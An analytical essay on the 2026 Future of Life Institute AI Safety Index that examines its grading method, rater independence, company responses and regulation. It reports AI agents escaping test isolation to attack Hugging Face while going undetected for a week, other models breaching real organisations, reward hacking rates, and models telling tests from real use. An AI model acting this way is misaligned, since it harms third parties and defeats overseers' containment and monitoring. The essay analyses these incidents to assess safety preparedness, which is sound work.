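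A fixed standard can give some companies high marks and others low ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average in the 2025 edition was 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. So a company can meet that standard if it wants to. Nobody has shown the same for existential safety. IBM only had to publish what it already knew, but existential safety depends partly on research.

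### Where the companies differ

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades for Summer 2026. The last column is the difference, in grade points, between the best and worst letter grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F | 2.3 |
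| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- | 2.6 |

Existential safety has by far the smallest spread. Anthropic has the best grade in every domain, sometimes tied, and Mistral has the worst, so the total gap between them is the sum of the last column, 14.6 points. Existential safety contributes 1.3 of those points, or 9%, and the other five domains contribute the rest.

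Grades vary widely in governance and information sharing partly because companies can earn credit there through decisions that don't require a scientific breakthrough. Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whereas the institute describes Mistral simply as a for-profit company.

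In December 2025, Cumming wrote of a "clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute's overall scores only partly support this. From summer 2025 to summer 2026, the gap between third and fourth place grew from 0.53 to 0.69 points. But the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek narrowed slightly, as Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 0.47.

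The existential safety grades are close together partly because of a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that most people who take it score near the minimum, where the scale can't distinguish them. If the institute rounds its averages down, as it seems to, an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7 points, about twice the range of any other letter up to B+. The true spread in existential safety scores could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the companies' practices may differ much more than their grades do.

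### What the letters hide

The average of a company's six letter grades doesn't match its published score. The table shows both, along with the average without the existential safety grade.

| Company | Average of six letters | Published score | Average without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.14 |
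| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Each of the nine companies has a higher published score than its letter grades imply, which is strong evidence that the institute rounds down in each domain. If it rounded to the nearest letter, some of the published scores should have been lower. The rounding also affects the ranking, since Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai by letter grades but 0.01 points behind it in the published scores.

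Two companies with an F can also have very different scores. For example, xAI's overall score is almost twice Mistral's. The six companies with an F in existential safety may be just as far apart.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of Meta's existential safety score, because that is its only F. Meta's overall score is 1.32, so its six domain averages add up to about 7.9 points. Its other five letter grades are together worth at least 6.3 points and less than 8.1. If each of those five averages was in the middle of its range, they add up to 7.2, which leaves about 0.7 for existential safety, on the border of a D-. Meta could have scored zero there only if nearly all of its other averages fell just short of the next letter. Its F is therefore probably near the top of the range, which fits the reviewers' positive remarks about its new interest in frontier risks. Mistral has five Fs,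 and the same calculation puts their average at 0.2 to 0.3 points.

The overall grade is even less informative. Anthropic's average without existential safety, its worst domain, is 2.8, a B-. Including that domain lowers the average by a quarter of a point. If the reviewers had given Anthropic zero points for existential safety, it would still average 2.33 and keep its C+ and first place. A reader who sees only the C+ can't tell whether the company has a weak plan for superintelligence or none.

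This happens because each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a good whistleblowing policy can make up for poor preparation against losing control. Averaging is reasonable if the domains are parts of one job and strength in one compensates for weakness in another. It is less reasonable when one domain concerns a catastrophe that transparency could not reverse.

### Why three companies got more than an F

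The top three companies' lead in existential safety comes from two of the Future of Life Institute's four indicators, technical research and support for outside researchers. A company can do both without having a strategy.

The institute's list of safety publications covers interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 on the list. Google DeepMind had the most in 2023, with 13. In 2025 Anthropic had 20, more than the other two combined.

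When reviewers assess outside support, they consider mentoring, funding and deep access to models, such as permission to retrain a model or test a version without safeguards. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentoring, provides mentors for the MATS training programme, and usually gives approved researchers $1,000 in credits to use its models. OpenAI offers similar credits. Google DeepMind's research fund looks more generous than OpenAI's donation, but the institute links to a third-party website for it, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own announcement.

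The leaders restrict deep access much more. Anthropic reserves it for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI reserves it for independent assessors it trusts. Google DeepMind says its grant recipients "may" get access to its models.

DeepSeek, which got an F, has no publications on the list, no mentoring programme and no grants. But it releases its models openly, along with snapshots saved during training, so any researcher can retrain a model or study how its behaviour developed. This gives outside researchers more access than any of the three leaders provides. The institute doesn't explain why the reviewers gave DeepSeek little credit for this. It may be because the same openness lets anyone remove the safeguards, or because DeepSeek presumably releases its models for commercial reasons.

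Both indicators measure what a company contributes to the field, not how well prepared it is. DeepSeek's engineers can also read Anthropic's papers. Anthropic probably benefits more from its own research, because the people who did it know how to apply it and can use unpublished results. But a company could sponsor a great deal of safety research without knowing what it would do if a model resisted correction. The credit for research is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is better prepared than DeepSeek to control a superintelligence.

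### Whether better testing and disclosure reduce the risk

Even if every company fails in existential safety, the differences between them in other areas may matter, partly because good testing and disclosure reduce risk today. A company that finds out before release that its model can help build a weapon can add safeguards, and one that publishes its results lets outsiders find its mistakes. These practices may also make a later plan possible, since a company that can't monitor its current coding agents is unlikely to be able to monitor a system that is better at hiding what it does.

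AI models do differ in how they behave. In late 2026, the safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests models from many companies on the same tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which broadly fits their grades in the index. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, although Google DeepMind has a better grade than xAI in all six of the index's domains.

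Google DeepMind did much better on another test, where its Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in the text it was reading. A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly advises readers to treat the index as a benchmark of how companies govern themselves rather than as a ranking of products.

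The attack on Hugging Face complicates the view that better testing makes companies safer. OpenAI leads the index in risk assessment, largely because it tests for a wider range of dangers than its competitors, but its agents carried out the attack during one of those tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) observes that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge in testing. This doesn't make testing a mistake, because a company that skipped the test might have discovered the same behaviour after release. But the risk assessment grade mainly reflects how widely a company looks for danger, and a company also has to contain what it finds. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model before its release, which could make even a broad set of tests less informative.

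People who think the differences matter should show that higher-graded companies cause less harm than lower-graded ones with models that are similarly capable and widely used. A simple count of incidents isn't enough, because OpenAI has far more users than Mistral, and companies that disclose more will seem to have more incidents.

The claim about later plans needs different evidence, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Anthropic had 18 publications on the list by the end of 2024, when it got a D+ for existential safety. It had 46 by the end of May 2026 and got a D+ again. The research may still contribute to a plan later, or the reviewers may expect more as models become more capable. But if research were steadily turning into a plan, the reviewers should eventually notice, and they have not done so in four editions.

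Even a real difference in safety between companies might not protect the public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within reach, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models until one agrees. Anthropic's safeguards are less useful if the attacker can switch to another company's model.

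Loss of control is different, because a company can only lose control of a superintelligence if it is able to build one. The most dangerous company may be whichever one builds it first, and that is more likely to be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind than Mistral. If so, the large gap between the top and bottom of the index matters much less than the differences among the leaders, which in existential safety are at most one step on the grading scale.

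### Whether the ranking flatters the leader

Others worry that a ranking gives the company in first place a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned. In the index's findings on risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute reports a similar complaint of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. That complaint is about how companies present themselves, but a first place awarded by independent experts would make such claims much more persuasive.

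Some readers take first place to mean more than it should. Krishan opens his article on the 2026 index by saying that independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. The experts ranked it first of nine companies but found that none had a credible plan to control what it is building. Krishan does report that finding later in the article. AFP's headline, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), summarizes the result better.

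A reputation for safety is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 at an expected value of more than $1 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the filing suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the risks of AI. A company with a D+ can be the best placed, because the claim only compares it with other companies.

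However, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the filing still downplays both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If he is right about the second point, the company sees some advantage in seeming like a normal business, and a reputation for caution could even put investors off.

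The critics should show that the ranking changes people's decisions. For example, a regulator might exempt Anthropic from a rule because it ranked first, or an engineer who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry might join the company. A misleading headline is only weak evidence of such a change. The critics should also show that the harm outweighs the benefit of putting pressure on the other companies.

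That pressure seems to have had some effect. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says the industry has begun to take the index more seriously. Four of the five American companies had answered the winter 2025 survey, and Meta, the exception, answered the next one. But xAI then failed to answer for the first time. Filling in a survey also takes little effort, so the participation rate is weak evidence about whether companies would make real sacrifices to improve their grades.

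Competition could improve safety without any ranking. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong files. But a model that behaved well only until it had the power to do otherwise would satisfy customers just as much as a trustworthy one, so the market gives companies little reason to find out which they have. An outside rating could give them one, but only if a bad grade for existential safety had consequences for the company.

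Anthropic's low grade for existential safety currently lowers its overall score by a quarter of a point. The institute could instead cap each company's overall grade at its grade for existential safety, which would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. No one would read those grades as praise, but the cap would also remove most of the reward for better testing and disclosure. For example, Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+ in 2026, but under the cap it would have stayed at an F.

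Publishing two headline grades would work better. Anthropic would get a B- for its current practices and a D+ for preparing for superintelligence, and journalists would find it harder to report the first without the second.

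## How much the raters' agreement proves

The low marks that the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have given AI developers are not three fully independent findings. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) presented the institute's and SaferAI's ratings as two respected nonprofits reaching the same conclusion. But the institute was already using SaferAI's criteria that July and published companies' scores on them, so counting the two ratings as separate findings partly counts SaferAI's work twice.

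### What the raters share

For the 2026 index, SaferAI also gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its ratings, which the institute's staff used when summarising companies' safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch supplied the list of research publications up to July 2025. The institute's reviewers decided the grades themselves. But all three raters rely mostly on the same public documents, so they can all make the same mistake.

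Agreement among raters proves less when they all rely on the same public documents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters always give an unprepared company a low mark, and mistakenly give a prepared one a low mark one time in five. If three raters make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong about a prepared company less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that one prepared company in ten keeps its plan secret, and the raters judge the others as before. Every rater who relies on public documents will give the secretive company a low mark, so all three will be wrong about 11% of prepared companies. A hundred more raters would only bring that down to 10%, because extra raters help correct for misread documents but can't see a secret plan.

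The borrowed material doesn't explain the low grades for existential safety, though. SaferAI's evidence goes into the separate grade for safety frameworks. AI Lab Watch's list of research by the companies does count towards existential safety, but that research is one of the reasons the top three got more than an F. Without the list, their grades might have been lower. The institute's own staff and reviewers found that no company has an explicit strategy.

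The raters also answer different questions, so their low marks don't all support the same conclusion. SaferAI's median score of 6% for companies' measures against loss of control is the closest thing to a second opinion on existential safety. SaferAI's researchers worked through a checklist, whereas the institute's reviewers each gave one letter grade for a whole domain. The two groups are unlikely to have misread the same documents in the same way, so their agreement is good evidence that the published plans are thin, but much weaker evidence about what companies have not published.

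News coverage adds no new evidence and sometimes introduces mistakes. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in the 2026 index, but Z.ai was fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

### The institute's campaigns and the reviewers' views

The Future of Life Institute was campaigning to slow AI down before it began grading companies. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing frontier models, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, signed the letter, but xAI has received an F for existential safety in every edition of the index. In 2025 the institute recruited public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI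 labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Tech Brew that he wants "an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it.

One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the campaign's 2025 statement, and another is whether it answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Both belong to the information sharing domain, so they don't affect the existential safety grade. But disagreeing with a campaign doesn't make a company less transparent, and the institute would look more impartial if it dropped the endorsement indicator.

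Several reviewers hold views similar to the institute's. Axios says the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, and names Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The week the 2026 index came out, Russell told a UN conference that the behaviour of AI systems in tests amounted to "big, flashing red warning lights". Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that advocates regulating AI.

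These views probably affect how much reviewers care about a missing plan more than whether they notice that it's missing. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away might not care that Google DeepMind hasn't said when it would halt development, but they would find the same gap in its documents. Anyone can also check the staff's finding that no company has put numerical bounds on the risk of losing control, and one counterexample would refute it.

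The companies would also have trouble dismissing the panel as alarmist, because the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement that Krueger initiated. They disagree with the reviewers mainly about whether to build the technology despite the risk.

Bias is a more serious worry with the standard for passing. A reviewer who believes that nobody can currently build superintelligence safely might fail every company regardless of what it published. The grade would then reflect the reviewer's view of building superintelligence at all, and a company couldn't improve it by planning better. Some of the reviewers' comments suggest this kind of bias. Several described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which criticizes what the companies are doing rather than how well they have planned for it.

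The institute could address this by asking each reviewer, before the next edition, to describe a document that would earn a C. Such a description would give companies something to aim for. If the reviewers couldn't provide one, readers would know that the low grades reflect a belief that no company should be building these systems. The institute could also add a reviewer who takes AI risk seriously but thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated, because a D+ from that person would be more persuasive than another from Russell.

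### What other bodies and the companies themselves have found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful check because it is a government-backed summary of the science that neither grades companies nor recommends policies. More than a hundred experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In February 2026, it concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

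The report partly supports the reviewers. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release. That supports the view that a company planning to build superintelligence can't rely on its tests alone. But the expert disagreement the report describes doesn't support the reviewers who write as if catastrophe were the expected outcome. A company without a plan is taking a risk, and the scientific evidence doesn't yet show how large that risk is.

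The report has some connection to the institute's campaign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Bengio joined a call in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public demands it and science finds a safe way forward. The institute also cites the international report as a reason for grading companies' strategies. However, Bengio had to produce the report with contributors from many countries who hold different views, so his own position probably influenced it less than the reviewers' positions influenced their grades.

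Companies' admissions are even better evidence, because a company usually has reasons to exaggerate how well prepared it is. Google DeepMind's researchers called their approach a roadmap rather than a solution, and OpenAI has written that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it was still implementing its safety framework, a year after publishing the current version. Anthropic and Meta described theirs as "substantially implemented", and only Google DeepMind claimed to have fully implemented its framework.

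OpenAI's admission to a critic that its framework was unfinished is stronger evidence than Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk before its share sale. Such a warning partly protects a company against lawsuits, which gives the company a reason to mention every danger its lawyers can identify. OpenAI had no such reason. These admissions don't prove that a D+ is the right grade, but they show that the reviewers' main finding is more than a campaigner's opinion. The companies agree that they haven't solved the problem. The main dispute is whether an unfinished research programme is an acceptable plan in the meantime.

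### How the companies replied

Most companies did not comment when the institute published its grades in December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google DeepMind told reporters it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and that xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The American Bazaar carried a reply from OpenAI, which said it shares its frameworks and research "to help advance industry standards" and keeps strengthening its protections "to prepare for future capabilities".

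None of these replies contradicts the grades. Google DeepMind promised to keep up with its models' abilities, but the reviewers wanted to know what it would do if it fell behind. OpenAI's point about sharing research is true, but the reviewers had already credited the company for it. Neither company named a plan that the reviewers had missed. A short press statement is a poor place to explain a technical strategy, but either company could have said that it had one.

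Google DeepMind complained earlier that SaferAI had overlooked some of its safety work. That complaint applies less to the Future of Life Institute's existential safety grade, because the institute's staff counted the company's research publications and summarised its long paper on AGI safety.

Mistral made the most substantial objection to the 2026 grades. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can modify the models and run them on their own computers. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that publish weights, and that customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also saw a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". It told AFP, in a comment published by NDTV, that the institute's framework doesn't suit how it develops models.

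Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. A company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer, and a customer might add better safeguards than Mistral would have. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored more than twice as high overall. The institute even counts open weights as support for outside researchers.

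A company that releases its models openly can still have a strategy. Mistral could say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release openly, and how it would test for them before release. It would have to decide this earlier than its competitors, because it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It could also develop its argument about the concentration of power, one of the subjects the institute asks companies to cover. The institute describes Mistral's leaders as consistently downplaying frontier risk. If they think the risk is small, they disagree with the reviewers about whether the company needs a plan, and a fairer survey wouldn't settle that disagreement.

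### Whether companies have plans they haven't disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI "controllable, safe and beneficial", and their answers are the best evidence on whether companies have secret plans. OpenAI and Meta said they had published one, and Anthropic and Z.ai said they had one internally. No company answered no, and the published answers to this question include none from Google DeepMind.

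Secrecy doesn't explain OpenAI's and Meta's grades. OpenAI linked to its statement of safety principles and Meta linked to its safety framework, and the institute's staff had summarised both documents for the reviewers. OpenAI thinks its principles amount to a plan and the reviewers disagree, but readers can open the document and decide for themselves. Meta's answer is harder to defend, because its framework makes no binding commitment on several of the ways people could lose control of AI.

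Anthropic's answer is confusing. The survey asked companies with an internal plan why they hadn't published it, and Anthropic responded with a link to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is public. The framework defines two levels of ability at which a model could sabotage its developers or escape their control. The reviewers had a summary of it, so it can't be the missing plan. If Anthropic has a fuller plan, it is most likely in the unredacted safety roadmap that the company shows its staff.

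Z.ai's internal strategy for superintelligence is probably modest. The survey asked companies to describe their safety teams and distinguish work on immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai listed one team of more than ten technical staff and described its work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. A company's strategy for superintelligence wouldn't be very good if nobody there was researching how to control it.

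The other four companies didn't answer the survey. Tegmark said the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV. The four companies may have lost some credit by not answering, but that probably didn't cause their Fs. Meta didn't answer the survey in winter 2025 but did in 2026, and xAI did the opposite. Both companies got an F both times.

A company can have good reasons to keep parts of its plan secret. Publishing exactly how it detects a misbehaving model may help attackers, or even future models that read the description during training, avoid detection. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules for halting a training run, which outsiders most need to hold the company to its plan. A serious plan would also be hard to hide completely, because hundreds of employees would have to know their part in it and some would eventually leave.

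OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably have useful internal material that the reviewers haven't seen, such as procedures for investigating a suspicious model. This material might justify a somewhat higher grade. It is much less likely that any of them has a complete strategy for controlling superintelligence and has kept it secret despite receiving a D or D+ every year.

Incomplete disclosure can also make a grade too high. The reviewers graded Anthropic without knowing that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April 2026. The company disclosed this on 30 July, eight weeks after the reviewers received their evidence.

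### What the incidents of 2026 add

The existential safety grade is about systems that no company has built yet. The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) quotes the institute calling companies "fundamentally unprepared" for the consequences of creating AI that matches human intellectual performance. A company can truthfully report that its latest model poses a low risk and still deserve an F, because the model may just not be capable enough to be dangerous, and the report doesn't show what the company will do with one that is.

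For the same reason, an accident with a current model can't prove that a company will lose control of a future one. But it does provide evidence of how the company's safeguards worked in practice, which the raters mostly lack.

The most serious case disclosed in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

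OpenAI's containment failed to keep the agents apart from one another or away from other people's systems, and its monitoring didn't lead the company to identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had received credit in the index for monitoring its coding agents, but that system covered standard internal use, which may not have included tests like this one. The delay matters a great deal for existential safety because, although a week might be long enough to investigate a break-in, a system trying to escape human control could do a lot in that time.

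METR also found that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test was scored. This makes the incident less alarming in one way, because METR did not find that they were pursuing a secret long-term goal. The test was also a hacking test, so OpenAI had asked the agents to attack something, though not Hugging Face. But the containment failed against agents that were not mainly trying to defeat it, and an agent that wanted to escape would presumably have been more careful to avoid attention. More than half of the agents went along with the attack, which is also bad news for any plan in which AI systems guard one another.

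Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one, had breached the three organisations because misconfigured tests let them reach real systems instead of confining them to simulated ones. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Configuration mistakes are much easier to fix than a model with hidden goals. But a company's staff will still make mistakes when its models are more capable, and a good plan has to allow for those mistakes.

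These incidents are more independent evidence than another rater's grade would be, because they don't depend on what Russell thinks about extinction or on how the institute's staff summarised a document. METR studied what the agents had actually done. The incidents support the reviewers' doubts about containment and monitoring at the two companies with the best grades, but they are weaker evidence on other parts of the verdict, such as whether OpenAI would halt development if its alignment research failed. Both companies responded by pausing some of their work, which suggests they can react to a visible failure.

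The incidents are weak evidence of which company is safest, because a company that tests less or monitors its models badly will have fewer accidents to disclose. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost marks for disclosing theirs while less open companies kept their grades, companies would have a reason to disclose less.

Deliberate drills would be a better check than accidents. An outside team could simulate a model that is trying to avoid its monitors, and measure how long the company takes to notice and shut it down. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in its survey whether they had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and only Z.ai claimed it had. OpenAI described its ability to withdraw a model quickly, which it used in 2025 after an update made one of its chatbots too flattering. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. OpenAI's withdrawal was useful practice,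 but it didn't test whether the company could shut down a model that was resisting.

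## Four views of what the shared result implies

People who agree that no AI company has an adequate plan for superintelligence still draw different conclusions. Some want governments to impose binding rules or forbid building superintelligence, and others want companies and governments to slow down together. A third group thinks nobody could have written such a plan yet, and a fourth thinks superintelligence is the wrong thing to grade companies on. These views lead to different predictions about the grades, so future editions of the index will give some evidence for or against each.

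### Binding rules or a prohibition

On one view, companies have had their chance to regulate themselves. They began writing their own safety frameworks in 2023, and the leading companies weakened their promises to pause as their models became more capable. The Future of Life Institute concludes that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". Max Tegmark said in the institute's press release, as Axios reported, that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Stuart Russell, on the institute's website, accuses companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". David Krueger calls their lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous".

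This view doesn't depend on executives being reckless. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion in lost business and spare the world $50 billion in expected damage, but only $1 billion of that damage would have fallen on the company. The pause is worth it for the world, but the company loses $9 billion. A law changes this by requiring its competitors to pause too. Companies also try to influence legislation, and the index's reviewers were especially critical of OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month, and having a connection to a political fundraising group called Leading the Future.

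Tegmark would prefer a licensing rule, under which a company must convince experts that its system is safe. His institute's October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

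For now, a licence and a prohibition would have much the same effect. A regulator that demanded proof of control over superintelligence would have to refuse every applicant, since the companies admit they don't have it. Once a company had a convincing safety case, it could get a licence, but under the prohibition it would still have to wait for other scientists and the public to agree.

The main objection is that a low grade shows that companies lack a plan, but governments may lack one too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first.

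Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't need to know how to align a superintelligence in order to refuse a company that doesn't know either. A medicines agency can reject a drug without inventing a better one. This is a good answer to the evidence dilemma because it counts the uncertainty against the company. It doesn't deal with foreign rivals, because the statement's signatories want everyone to stop and no national legislature can make that happen.

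If this view is right, existential safety grades will stay about where they are until a law forces companies to change, and then rise for every company the law covers. It would count against the view if a company voluntarily earned a C and kept to a limit that hurt its business while competitors went ahead, or if strict laws came into force and the grades didn't move. Mistral's last place in the index, despite the EU's lead in regulating AI, is only weak evidence against the view, because the European Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The next editions will be a fairer test.

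### What existing laws require

The Future of Life Institute says its index highlights existential risk strategy partly because leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. That is broadly right, but readers could wrongly conclude that the frameworks don't cover existential risk at all. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both cover loss of control.

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can sign the code of practice to help show that it meets them. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the risk tolerance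 SaferAI looks for in companies' frameworks, although the company still chooses the level.

SB 53 counts a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It also requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

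New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 overlap with SB 53. According to the institute's summary, all three require a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Illinois also requires independent audits. California and Illinois protect employees who report a catastrophic danger, and require developers to give staff an anonymous channel for such reports and monthly updates on the investigation.

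These laws mostly deal with models that a company already has or will soon have. The existential safety grade also depends on how the company would control a superintelligence, who would govern it, and how insiders would be stopped from using it to seize power. A company could probably comply with SB 53 and still get an F. Legislators have a reason to keep the scope narrow, since no court could judge whether a plan to align a superintelligence would work. But legislators could require a company to name who can halt a training run and what evidence would lead that person to do so, and a court could check whether the company had named both.

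The index's reviewers saw little of this. The institute says it identified the most relevant legal provisions for each domain, but the grading sheet for existential safety summarises only Chinese policy and lists no provisions from Europe or the United States. The omission probably made little difference to the grades, because the reviewers could read what companies had written about loss of control, but it left them without the best evidence against the institute's claim.

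Companies can also satisfy a law with a document that doesn't describe their actual plans. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to set out what it really intends to do. If he is right, a regulator who reads only the framework will learn little about how the company makes decisions.

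Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

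Anthropic has proposed a stricter law. Amodei wrote in June that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified outsiders would have to test models for four dangers, including loss of control and the automation of AI research. This would give a government agency a veto over releases, which SB 53 does not. But the veto would not prevent a model from escaping while only its developer is using it, so the law would also have to cover training and internal use.

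### A coordinated slowdown

People who favour a coordinated slowdown think no company has passed because none can take as long as the work requires while its competitors keep going. If bad management at individual companies explained the low grades, a better-managed competitor should have passed by now.

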